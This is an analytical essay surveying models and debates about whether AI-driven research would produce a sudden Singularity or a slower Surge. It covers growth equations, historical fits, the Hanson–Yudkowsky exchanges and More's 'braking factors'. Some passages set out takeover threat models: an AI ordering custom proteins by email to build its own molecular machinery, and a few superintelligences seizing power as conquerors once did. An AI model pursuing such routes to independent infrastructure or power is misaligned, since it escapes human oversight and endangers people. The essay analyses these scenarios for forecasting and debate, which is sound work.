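Here A is the quality of AI software, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour raises the output of ideas, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential. If AI does all the research, L is proportional to A, because more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same chips. Then dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β), and A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

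Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that this condition likely holds, because AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses these values in an example where software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months.

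The value of λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling research labour multiplies the output of ideas by 2.6, whereas Jones's theory puts λ at 1 or below because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 1 and the same β, growth would be slightly slower than exponential. The estimates are also very uncertain, with one 90 percent interval for r running from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues show that a distribution matching this interval gives a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. In half of the cases where it does, the curve reaches infinity within about 17 months, but in 7 percent it takes more than ten years. When r is only just above 1, the curve can look exponential for a very long time.

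Computing power is a further obstacle, since AI researchers need it for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives conditions for an explosion driven by software alone. They depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of computing power:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the one already given, λ > β.
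- If σ equals 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.
- If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

If the estimates of Chan and colleagues carried over to this model, an explosion would occur in the first case, in the second only if γ were below about 28 percent, and not in the third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that could hold research back in the same way, including human labour, data and computing power for training.

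Two other models define the threshold differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns to making AI more efficient from the returns to making it more capable. It combines them in a quantity r*, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when r* exceeds 1. Each additional percent of cumulative research then raises the growth rate by r* − 1 percent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) adds the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

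All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but an AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite, however large the improvements are. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. For example, if the nth round takes 1/n years, capability stays finite at every date even if each round brings an enormous improvement, whereas rounds that take 1/n^1.01 years make it infinite at a finite date even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

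Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the normal case, although it occurs only in a narrow range of the continuous equations. He expects the generation time to reach a minimum. Growth would then settle into a fast exponential, as it does under Benford's resistance, and eventually level off at some ceiling.

Li and colleagues similarly prove that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research removes the infinity from their model. But with r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had improved a thousandfold would then reach a millionfold improvement about six months later and a trillionfold after about a year. They also find that moving a constant share of the AI workforce from capabilities research to other work, such as safety, only postpones infinity. To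 turn the explosion into exponential growth, the share would have to rise to 47 percent at ten times the starting capability and 85 percent at a thousand times.

For practical purposes, the speed of a finite explosion matters more than whether the equation reaches infinity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software improvement has a limit and that computing power stays constant. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. These figures depend heavily on the authors' guesses for three parameters, including how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

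### Telling the curves apart early

If the difference between wall and surge is as subtle as Kurzweil thought, someone living on the early part of the curve may be unable to tell which one it is. Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need for the easier task of telling steady exponential growth from acceleration. In their model, progress consists of separate ideas, each of which improves AI by the same percentage. The observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the initial rate and knows exactly how much faster ideas would come if progress were accelerating. The observer only has to decide which of the two cases is real, and accepts a 5 percent risk of error.

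| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Expected time to a verdict | Expected time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Many small ideas give useful warning, but a few large ones give almost none. Real observers would do worse, because they see published papers and product releases instead of ideas, and they don't know the initial rate. If they also don't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations can rule out very weak acceleration.

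It is even harder to tell a double exponential from a curve that becomes infinite, because both accelerate. Whether the integral of 1/f(W) converges depends on how f behaves at levels of W that nobody has reached yet. Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. This looks like an approaching singularity, but if the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite. It would grow as e^(0.05t²), which has the same form as the formula misprinted in Kurzweil's dialogue.

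Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the measure. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, and for many abilities neither scale is obviously the right one. Ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Taking logarithms doesn't remove an infinity, but the infinity may be harmless. For example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability merely reaches 100 percent.

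### Fitting the curves to history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) to two thousand years of world population. When B is above zero, the growth rate rises with the population, which makes sense if more people have more ideas for others to copy. The solution is a hyperbola, and their fitted curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve stopped fitting decades before that date, because births per woman fell by half between the early 1950s and the late 2010s.

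In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series to a million years and estimated B at between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the specification. A value of 1 means that the growth rate is proportional to population. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman used gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks to the equation, so that it gives probabilities for different paths instead of a single curve. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. In his model, the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance that output would never become infinite was practically zero.

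Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's range, which is impressive for such a simple equation. But growth was faster than the model predicts during the industrial revolution, and since 1960 it has fallen increasingly short of the predictions. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019. If each later doubling took 32 percent less time than the last, as B = 0.55 implies, world product would become infinite around 2060 instead of 2047. The same method does badly with other series. For output per person, it puts the median date for the explosion before 6600 BCE. The early data are also largely guesswork.

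Roodman did not expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources, and output rose toward infinity, then collapsed to zero.

*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits the same kind of history with curves that stay finite. It describes two million years of world product as three exponentials, called hunting, farming and industry. Hanson took most of the data from the economist Brad De Long and revised the prehistoric population figures. Each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continues, a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

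He thought the evidence suggested this only weakly, and three modes provide only two transitions to learn from, so his forecasts varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a post to the Extropians' list that June, Hanson (1998) expected the next mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated the same month, Hanson (1998) put the move to fast growth about 150 years away. The essay uses a different model, in which growth depends on the share of capital that people devote to making more capital. With his standard values, total growth is s(p − n)/(i − s). Here s is that share, or savings rate, p is the 3 percent a year by which people discount the future, n is population growth of 1.4 percent, and i is the part of an investment's return that the investor keeps, which he set somewhat arbitrarily at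 one half. For 1995 he put s at 34 percent, which gives growth of 3.4 percent a year. At 45 percent growth would be 14 percent, and at 49 percent it would be 78 percent. Growth approaches infinity as the savings rate approaches i, and the world has been moving slowly toward that rate since 1750.

A sequence of exponentials can also produce infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose that every growth mode lasts for eight doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last. The industrial mode, doubling every 15 years, lasts 120 years. The next lasts 14 months, and the one after that four days. The whole infinite sequence ends after about 121 years, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. A "series of surges" like the one More described in 2012 therefore rules out a Singularity only if the later surges are not much faster than the earlier ones.

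S-curves give the opposite forecast. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted them to lists of milestones in cosmic and human history in the early 2000s, and concluded that change was already near its fastest and would soon slow down. Such a fit depends on who chooses the milestones, and recent events tend to look more important than distant ones. Data from the early part of the curve also give almost no information about where its ceiling is. The standard S-curve follows dy/dt = g·y(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. When y is 1 percent of L, growth is only 1 percent slower than exponential, and when y is a millionth of L, the difference is far too small to measure.

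*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also gives evidence that recent growth has not even been exponential. It compares two models of total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Productivity grows by a constant percentage in the first model and by a constant amount in the second. Across countries and periods, the data supported the second model, even when the statistical procedure started from a low prior probability for it. If this is right, a Surge would need a break with the recent trend in productivity, just as a Singularity would.

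## Why expect a discontinuous Singularity, and what are the objections?

Whether a growth equation runs to infinity depends on how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own improvement, which can't be worked out from mathematics alone. People who expect a sudden break have argued from evolution, computer science and the history of invention that the feedback will be strong. Their critics have mostly accepted that machines can surpass humans but disputed how quickly it would happen.

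### Vinge's analogy with evolution

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the arrival of superhuman machines with earlier increases in the speed of adaptation. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and reject bad ideas before acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Because computers will run such simulations faster still, Vinge inferred that superhuman machines would leave human progress as far behind as humans had left the lower animals, and that they would create their own successors even faster.

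The analogy covers thinking, but the machines would also have to build things. Benford objected in 1998 that anyone who went far beyond human limits would still need the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people who stayed behind. He did not explain how they would build it. The main reason for expecting a Surge instead is that the physical and social world changes slowly.

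Hanson (1998), in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, tried to make the analogy testable. He read it as the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that human progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to the last century while brains ran at the same speed, and that economic growth hardly changed when computers then became enormously faster.

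The first point shows that things other than processor speed can accelerate progress, which Vinge could accept. The second is more damaging. Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians' list, replied that computers might still have done too little of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson answered that even if computers came to do most of that thinking and kept improving at their usual rate, the result would be a doubling about every two years. That would mean a 32-fold increase in a decade, which is extremely fast but closer to a Surge than to a Singularity.

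### A program that improves itself

In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as runaway positive feedback. He expected two stages. In the first, which might last a generation, slightly superhuman minds speed up technology, which in turn improves minds. In the second, a "seed" AI begins to rewrite itself, and each version is better at making the next. He wrote that this stage could take a fraction of a second and start from a program far less capable than a human. He called 2005 a target date for the Singularity, not a prediction.

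Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, so it would be unfair to judge the argument by that version. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) instead treats self-improvement as an investment and asks how much more thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to improve how it thinks.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed therefore depends on the delay before each return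 as well as on its size. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that invests an amount of work w gets back log w, and reinvesting the return adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs take over a growing share of the world's thinking, and economic growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
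- **Explosion (k far above 1, with short delays).** An AI improves its own software or gets hold of more computers, and uses the gains at once to find further improvements.

He expects the explosion, partly because repeated reinvestment favours quick gains over large ones. An investment that grows by 0.1 percent an hour multiplies about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. A self-improving AI would therefore rewrite its code or rent existing computers before waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He leaves open whether the period before superintelligence would last years, months, days or seconds.

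His main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one would expect if each improvement were much harder than the last. Brains also grew only about fourfold in five million years, so large gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if additional thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, natural selection should have favored smaller brains that did the same work with less energy as brain design improved. Brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

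This is reasonable evidence that the path up to human intelligence did not get much steeper. We can infer little from it about the path beyond, and Yudkowsky admits that it yields hardly any numbers. A critic can also attribute most of the human advantage over chimpanzees to gains that happen only once, such as acquiring language, which lets millions of people build on one another's discoveries. Hanson argued in 1998 that this was perhaps the most important recent step in evolution.

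Yudkowsky answers that humans may have barely crossed this threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy whole skills to one another. He then considers the objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. The printing press is evidence against this, since it came long after language and writing and still seems to have brought very large gains. But nobody knows how many such gains are left.

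Yudkowsky also tries to explain how an AI could get the infrastructure that Vinge left unexplained. An AI that could predict how proteins fold might email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, use the products to build molecular factories, and soon have machinery of its own. He wrote that if pure thinking could solve the folding problem, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could determine them. Six years later, there are still no molecular factories. A superintelligence might yet find a way to build them, but getting from prediction to construction evidently takes much longer than this scenario assumed.

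### From human-level to far superhuman

More's first doubt in 1998 was about progress just beyond human-level AI. He was sure that human-level AI would come and granted that people could then easily run it faster, but he argued that speed alone would not make it think better. He used Vinge's own example of a speeded-up dog, which still can't play chess or solve a differential equation. Similarly, he argued, a very fast human-level mind would have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

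He then pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves smarter, and he asked why human-level AIs should do better. One AI may think much faster than one person, but people can divide the work among a community. More did expect millions of fast AIs working together to bring "impressively swift improvements", but no radical discontinuity.

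Vinge did not really answer this objection and instead discussed the possibility that human-level machines might never arrive. Yudkowsky took the objection more seriously and called it the best anyone had raised. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he replied that an AI with every human ability would also have the speed and precision of ordinary software, so it would already surpass people overall.

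He expected such an AI to get stuck for a while and then improve in a sharp "snap" that would start below human level and go straight past it. Yudkowsky gave the reason the next day. Either each gain in intelligence brings enough further gain to keep the process going, or it doesn't. A self-improving program should therefore spend most of its time stalled or racing ahead rather than improving steadily.

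The size of the sudden jump in intelligence would depend on how inefficiently the first human-level AI used its hardware. If it needed a hundred times a brain's computing power to match a human, learning to work as efficiently as a brain would free 99 percent of its hardware for going beyond human level. If it needed only a tenth of a brain's computing power, it would have no such reserve and might stay at human level through two or three doublings of hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that this plateau could last ten years at most. He also conceded that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could mean that minds in general tend to get stuck at that level.

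His later work adds to the case against More in three areas:

Max More assumed that a community of people can match one fast mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team", with about five thousand people voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently, whereas AIs could run as identical copies and share their thoughts directly. One chess game is weak evidence about research, where people specialise and don't vote on each step. Still, copying a trained researcher in minutes would almost certainly be a great advantage.

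A fast mind gets through a sequence of dependent steps sooner. Adding people does not help with such steps, because nobody can improve an invention before someone has made it. Yudkowsky nevertheless moved closer to More's view of speed. At seventeen he had liked to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research, but by 2013 he no longer thought hardware speed would matter much. He agreed that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences and expected the large gains to come from better algorithms.

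**Access to one's own design.** Human scientists can't rewrite their neurons, enlarge their brains or try out a new version of themselves overnight. Their failure to make themselves smarter is therefore weak evidence that a program that can change itself in these ways would fail too. This seems to me the best reply to More.

The third advantage is smaller for the AI systems built so far. In 1998 Yudkowsky imagined a program that would read and rewrite its own code, but a modern neural network consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and having access to them does not mean understanding them. Developers improve such systems largely by training new ones, so, in terms of the reactor, much of the return is delayed. More's doubt still applies in a narrower form. Human-level AI would probably improve itself faster than people have improved themselves, but the time and computing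 power needed for each new version could keep the process from being sudden.

### Hanson and the many small insights

Hanson asked what evidence besides the history of similar processes could support an explosion, and he drew three lessons from that history. People make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder as people get better at finding them. Improvement happens across the whole world economy rather than through one creature improving itself. Large, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He had given examples in his earlier commentary. Students learn how to learn, yet the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had also become harder to design.

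Yudkowsky rejected all such analogies, including those that favoured his own side. When Hanson wrote that humans had been improving themselves for a long time, Yudkowsky replied that evolution had improved humans from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. Hanson pointed out that cultures can also change themselves by choosing what to teach the young.

The two then argued about how AI had progressed. Hanson wrote that if the progress had come from half a dozen great insights, someone could put them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He cited Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, a program that could improve its own rules of thumb. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that people had already found most of the big ideas and that further progress depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. He went on to build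 CYC, a huge hand-made database of common sense.

Yudkowsky responded by writing most of the page. He summed up five AI systems in one sentence each and general relativity in two, though he admitted that those two take years to understand. He said that Lenat had succeeded with a big insight but failed when he turned to small ones, since CYC had missed all its major goals.

Later history partly supports both of them. One of the five was the neural network, which captures a pattern in many small trainable elements, so no one has to program it. That idea, rather than CYC's approach, now underlies almost all of AI. But neural networks became powerful through decades of small improvements in training methods, chips and data. They also need an enormous amount of knowledge, as Lenat thought, though they get it from data rather than from people typing it in.

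John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson wanted to know why it would rise that much before he answered. If AI needs many small insights, one isolated program is unlikely to leap ahead after a single discovery, but Hanson's argument doesn't rule out a very large number of automated researchers finding those insights quickly.

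Hanson also argued from history that past breakthroughs had raised growth rates rather than causing sudden jumps in level. The Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. In his view, evolution had suddenly made humans smarter, and their intelligence had then sped up culture and population. But that intelligence had not gone on to improve itself, so the episode could not show what happens when intelligence does.

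Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its own tools to improve its tools. He noted that such loops are common, with one type of tool helping to improve a second, which helps to improve a third, and so on back to the first. Sometimes a set of tools has short, strong loops and improves very quickly, but these bursts usually end soon. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to build tools that made people better at building tools. Engelbart's laboratory was brilliant, but it did not outgrow the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky replied that the laboratory's loop was too weak, because a mouse and a text editor speed up only a small part of a researcher's work and leave the brain unchanged.

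The deepest disagreement was about whether one project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson expected any single AI to contribute a tiny fraction of total progress and to get most of what it needed through trade and copying, as firms do. In that case, intelligence would grow across the whole economy. This is an objection to a local explosion more than to a fast one, since Hanson himself thought the world economy could double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

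### Thorstad, Szabo and diminishing returns

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. To produce a break in history, machine intelligence would have to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was perhaps a hundred or a thousand times the human level, or as far above humans as humans are above mice. Even doubling every two years would be too slow. In one of Bostrom's models, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite two or three days later. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that we should give them very little credence until someone provides it.

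He is right that the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts such growth. How much evidence they need depends on what the prediction is compared with. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson compares the Singularity with the invention of agriculture, Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, and others compare it with failed prophecies of a new world, and that each thinks the choice is obvious. AI researchers do not treat the idea as absurd. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI.

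Thorstad's second argument is that good ideas get harder to find as more of them are found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States; in the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in the researcher. If he is right, this casts doubt on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

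The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes chips about three million times better, and the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold to achieve this. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14 percent more effort than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled the number of researchers. Returns that diminish this slowly would not prevent an explosion, and Forethought's estimates for AI software support the same conclusion. Thorstad observes that many models of the singularity already include diminishing returns. Including them is a concession, but it also means that diminishing returns alone do not refute the models.

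His argument from bottlenecks seems stronger to me. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This would still fit a decade of research into a year. To fit a century of research into a year, 99 percent of the work would have to become arbitrarily fast. Much of the chip industry's work is building factories and running experiments, which programs can't copy the way they copy themselves.

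Yudkowsky had considered this problem nine years earlier. He noted that most laboratories close at night, so researchers are scarcer than equipment in most fields, although telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock. If equipment became the limit, he argued, people would invest in faster equipment. He admitted that building it would take time, and that the wait might slow the explosion, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. He and Thorstad agree that bottlenecks could slow an explosion but disagree about how long they would last.

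Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had been active among the Extropians, objected in 2011 that real-world growth that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. World population is a clear example. It fell below von Foerster's hyperbola, and the United Nations now expects it to level off.

Szabo is almost certainly right that the growth of intelligence will level off somewhere, but this counts against a Singularity only if the ceiling is close to the human level or growth slows well before reaching it. An S-curve that climbs from human level to a thousand times that level within six months would still be a sudden break. Yudkowsky sees no reason for the curve to flatten just above the human level. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Szabo also expected specialised machines to beat any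 general intelligence in the marketplace, but the success of general-purpose language models has made that look much less likely.

### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

Vinge supplied one of the best arguments against his own forecast. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it was obvious all along that no Singularity would happen. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. A machine a million times as powerful would then bring only twice the gain of a machine a thousand times as powerful. Yudkowsky's fizzle follows the same logarithmic relation. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

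In this future, people keep trying to build larger and more complex systems, which keep failing. The Y2K problem, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, is remembered as the first famous case. Vinge had described a similar outcome in 1993. If single neurons did much more computing than most experts believed, computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate its complex design. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". This period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

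Vinge suggested an early test of which future was coming. If programmers kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, a Singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals. Neural networks, which developers train and do not fully understand, began to dominate AI around 2012, fourteen years after he wrote this. By his test, that is evidence for a Singularity. It suggests that software can get past the barrier of complexity, but not that it will do so suddenly. Neural networks also have diminishing returns, since each further reduction in their errors tends to take several times as much computing power.

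### The jump and its date

Hanson called his disagreement with Vinge one of timing, which can mean either how soon human-level AI arrives or how quickly far superhuman AI follows it. Only an objection about how quickly it follows counts against a sudden jump.

| Objection | Attacks the jump? | Attacks the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking is not better thinking (More) | Yes | No |
| Progress needs many small insights, found across the whole economy (Hanson) | Yes, above all a jump by one project | Partly, since human-level AI needs them too |
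| Ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks remain (Thorstad) | Yes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Growth follows S-curves (Szabo) | Only if growth slows near the human level | No |
| Software gains little from better hardware (Vinge) | Yes | Yes, and human-level AI may never come |
| Brains compute more than experts thought (Vinge) | No | Yes |
| Moore's law is ending | No, if the gains come from software | Yes |

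The jump can be larger if human-level AI arrives later. Vinge expected the software for a human-level mind to take many false starts, so that by the time someone succeeded, the hardware would be well beyond a brain's power. The first such mind would then have room to grow at once. Yudkowsky similarly warned against deliberately running a slow, inefficient AI on a vast number of computers to gain time, because when that AI found a better algorithm, it would already have the hardware to exploit it.

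## Why expect a Surge, and what are the objections?

In 1998 More doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligence. He also argued that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would have to act through people, companies and physical things, and he expected these to determine the pace of change.

### A fast mind in a slow economy

More conceded that pure thought might advance very quickly. But a superintelligence needs plenty of money and the cooperation of others to change the world, and it has to run experiments and wait for the results. If it designs a better engine, someone must still pay for the prototype, build the factory and persuade customers to switch. More wrote that "the speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" would limit physical and organisational change.

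More therefore expected superintelligences to join the existing economy. They would speed it up a little, but would mostly work at the pace of the large organisations that still dominated it. The size of the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He thought that one or even a few would hardly accelerate development overall. If superintelligence came from closer integration of people and machines, the route he found most likely, it could spread quickly. Change would then be faster, but institutions would still keep it from being sudden.

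History gives some reason to doubt that a few superintelligences would matter so little. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how Portuguese captains used guns and navigation to control sea routes in regions far larger and richer than Portugal, and how Norman knights with a modest edge in technology and organisation came to dominate more populous societies. The Portuguese took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz within seventeen years of Vasco da Gama's arrival in India in 1498, and the Normans held most of the land in England twenty years after invading.

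In both cases, though, power changed hands much faster than daily life changed. English peasants ploughed the same fields for new lords, and most people in Asia never met a Portuguese. So More could accept that a few superintelligences might seize power quickly and still deny that they could transform the human condition quickly. The precedents do weaken one step of his argument, because a conqueror can force people to cooperate, while an investor or inventor has to negotiate with them.

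More allowed one exception. Physical change would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". Bostrom, in the same discussion, thought there might be a Singularity even without nanotechnology. Nobody could then turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thinking and conscious experience. Most of More's obstacles concern factories and firms, so they would do much less to slow a change that happened inside computers.

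### The brakes

In 2002 More called the things that slow the effects of technology "braking factors", and he still uses the metaphor. In his dialogue with Kurzweil, he accepted that Kurzweil's curves might describe the invention of new technologies very well, at least where computing drives them, but doubted that they described the use of those technologies. Steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the internet had all taken decades after their introduction to have widespread effects.

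His most detailed example came from his work as a business consultant. Companies were buying customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a shared record of customers and possible sales. These projects often failed even though the software worked, because the companies had not changed their procedures or how they rewarded employees. A salesperson who earns commission has little reason to enter a promising lead into a system where a colleague can see it.

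*Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) gives a longer list of obstacles: adoption rates, organisational inertia, cognitive biases, sunk costs (money already spent on older equipment), activist opposition, and regulation with the costs that bureaucracies impose. More's example of regulation is nuclear power in the United States. He also lists a failure to achieve superintelligent AI, which would prevent the invention itself, not just slow its effects.

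The 2025 essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", in More's newsletter *Extropic Thoughts*, keeps the 1998 argument and applies it to current AI. It adds electrification as a precedent, distrust of AI as a psychological brake, and differences between countries' rules, which could make AI spread unevenly. More expects these brakes to work whether or not anyone wants them to, and he is not asking anyone to stop AI.

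But the brakes lead to a Surge only if they are of roughly the right strength. If they are too weak, they delay a Singularity by only a few months. If they are too strong, the result is one of More's slower scenarios, such as Linear Progressive or even Full Stop. A list of brakes shows that change will be slower than the technology alone would allow, but showing that the outcome will be a Surge also requires an estimate of their strength.

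More admitted in 2002 that he could not model these brakes formally. He guessed they might delay the transition to a posthuman condition by a couple of years, or perhaps twenty. He also expected psychology and culture to stop holding technology back once people understood their own thinking and emotions well enough to change them. Kurzweil's models might therefore overstate progress early on and understate it in the last stages, when practice catches up. This is awkward for someone who expects a Surge, because if the brakes hold back the use of many inventions for decades and then fail together, the final stage could be very abrupt.

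### How much a bottleneck slows things down

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks follows a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction s of the work can't go any faster and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster.

Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight years of thinking and two years of building and testing. A superintelligence that thinks 1,000 times faster would do the thinking in three days, but the building and testing would still take two years. The whole project would go only about five times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would save just three more days.

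The result depends almost entirely on what happens to the slow fifth of the work. The table applies the same proportions to a hundred years of technical progress.

| What happens to the slow 20 percent | Overall speed-up | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| It stays as slow as before | 5 times | 20 years |
| Researchers find a way around half of it | 10 times | 10 years |
| It becomes 10 times faster | 48 times | 2 years |
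| It becomes 1,000 times faster | 1,000 times | 5 weeks |

The first row describes a Surge and the last a Singularity. Robots that build and test around the clock, or simulations accurate enough to replace most experiments, might produce the outcome in the third row. More's argument therefore depends on building and testing staying slow even after a superintelligence has started to work on speeding them up. It would have most reason to improve these steps, since it would know they were holding it up.

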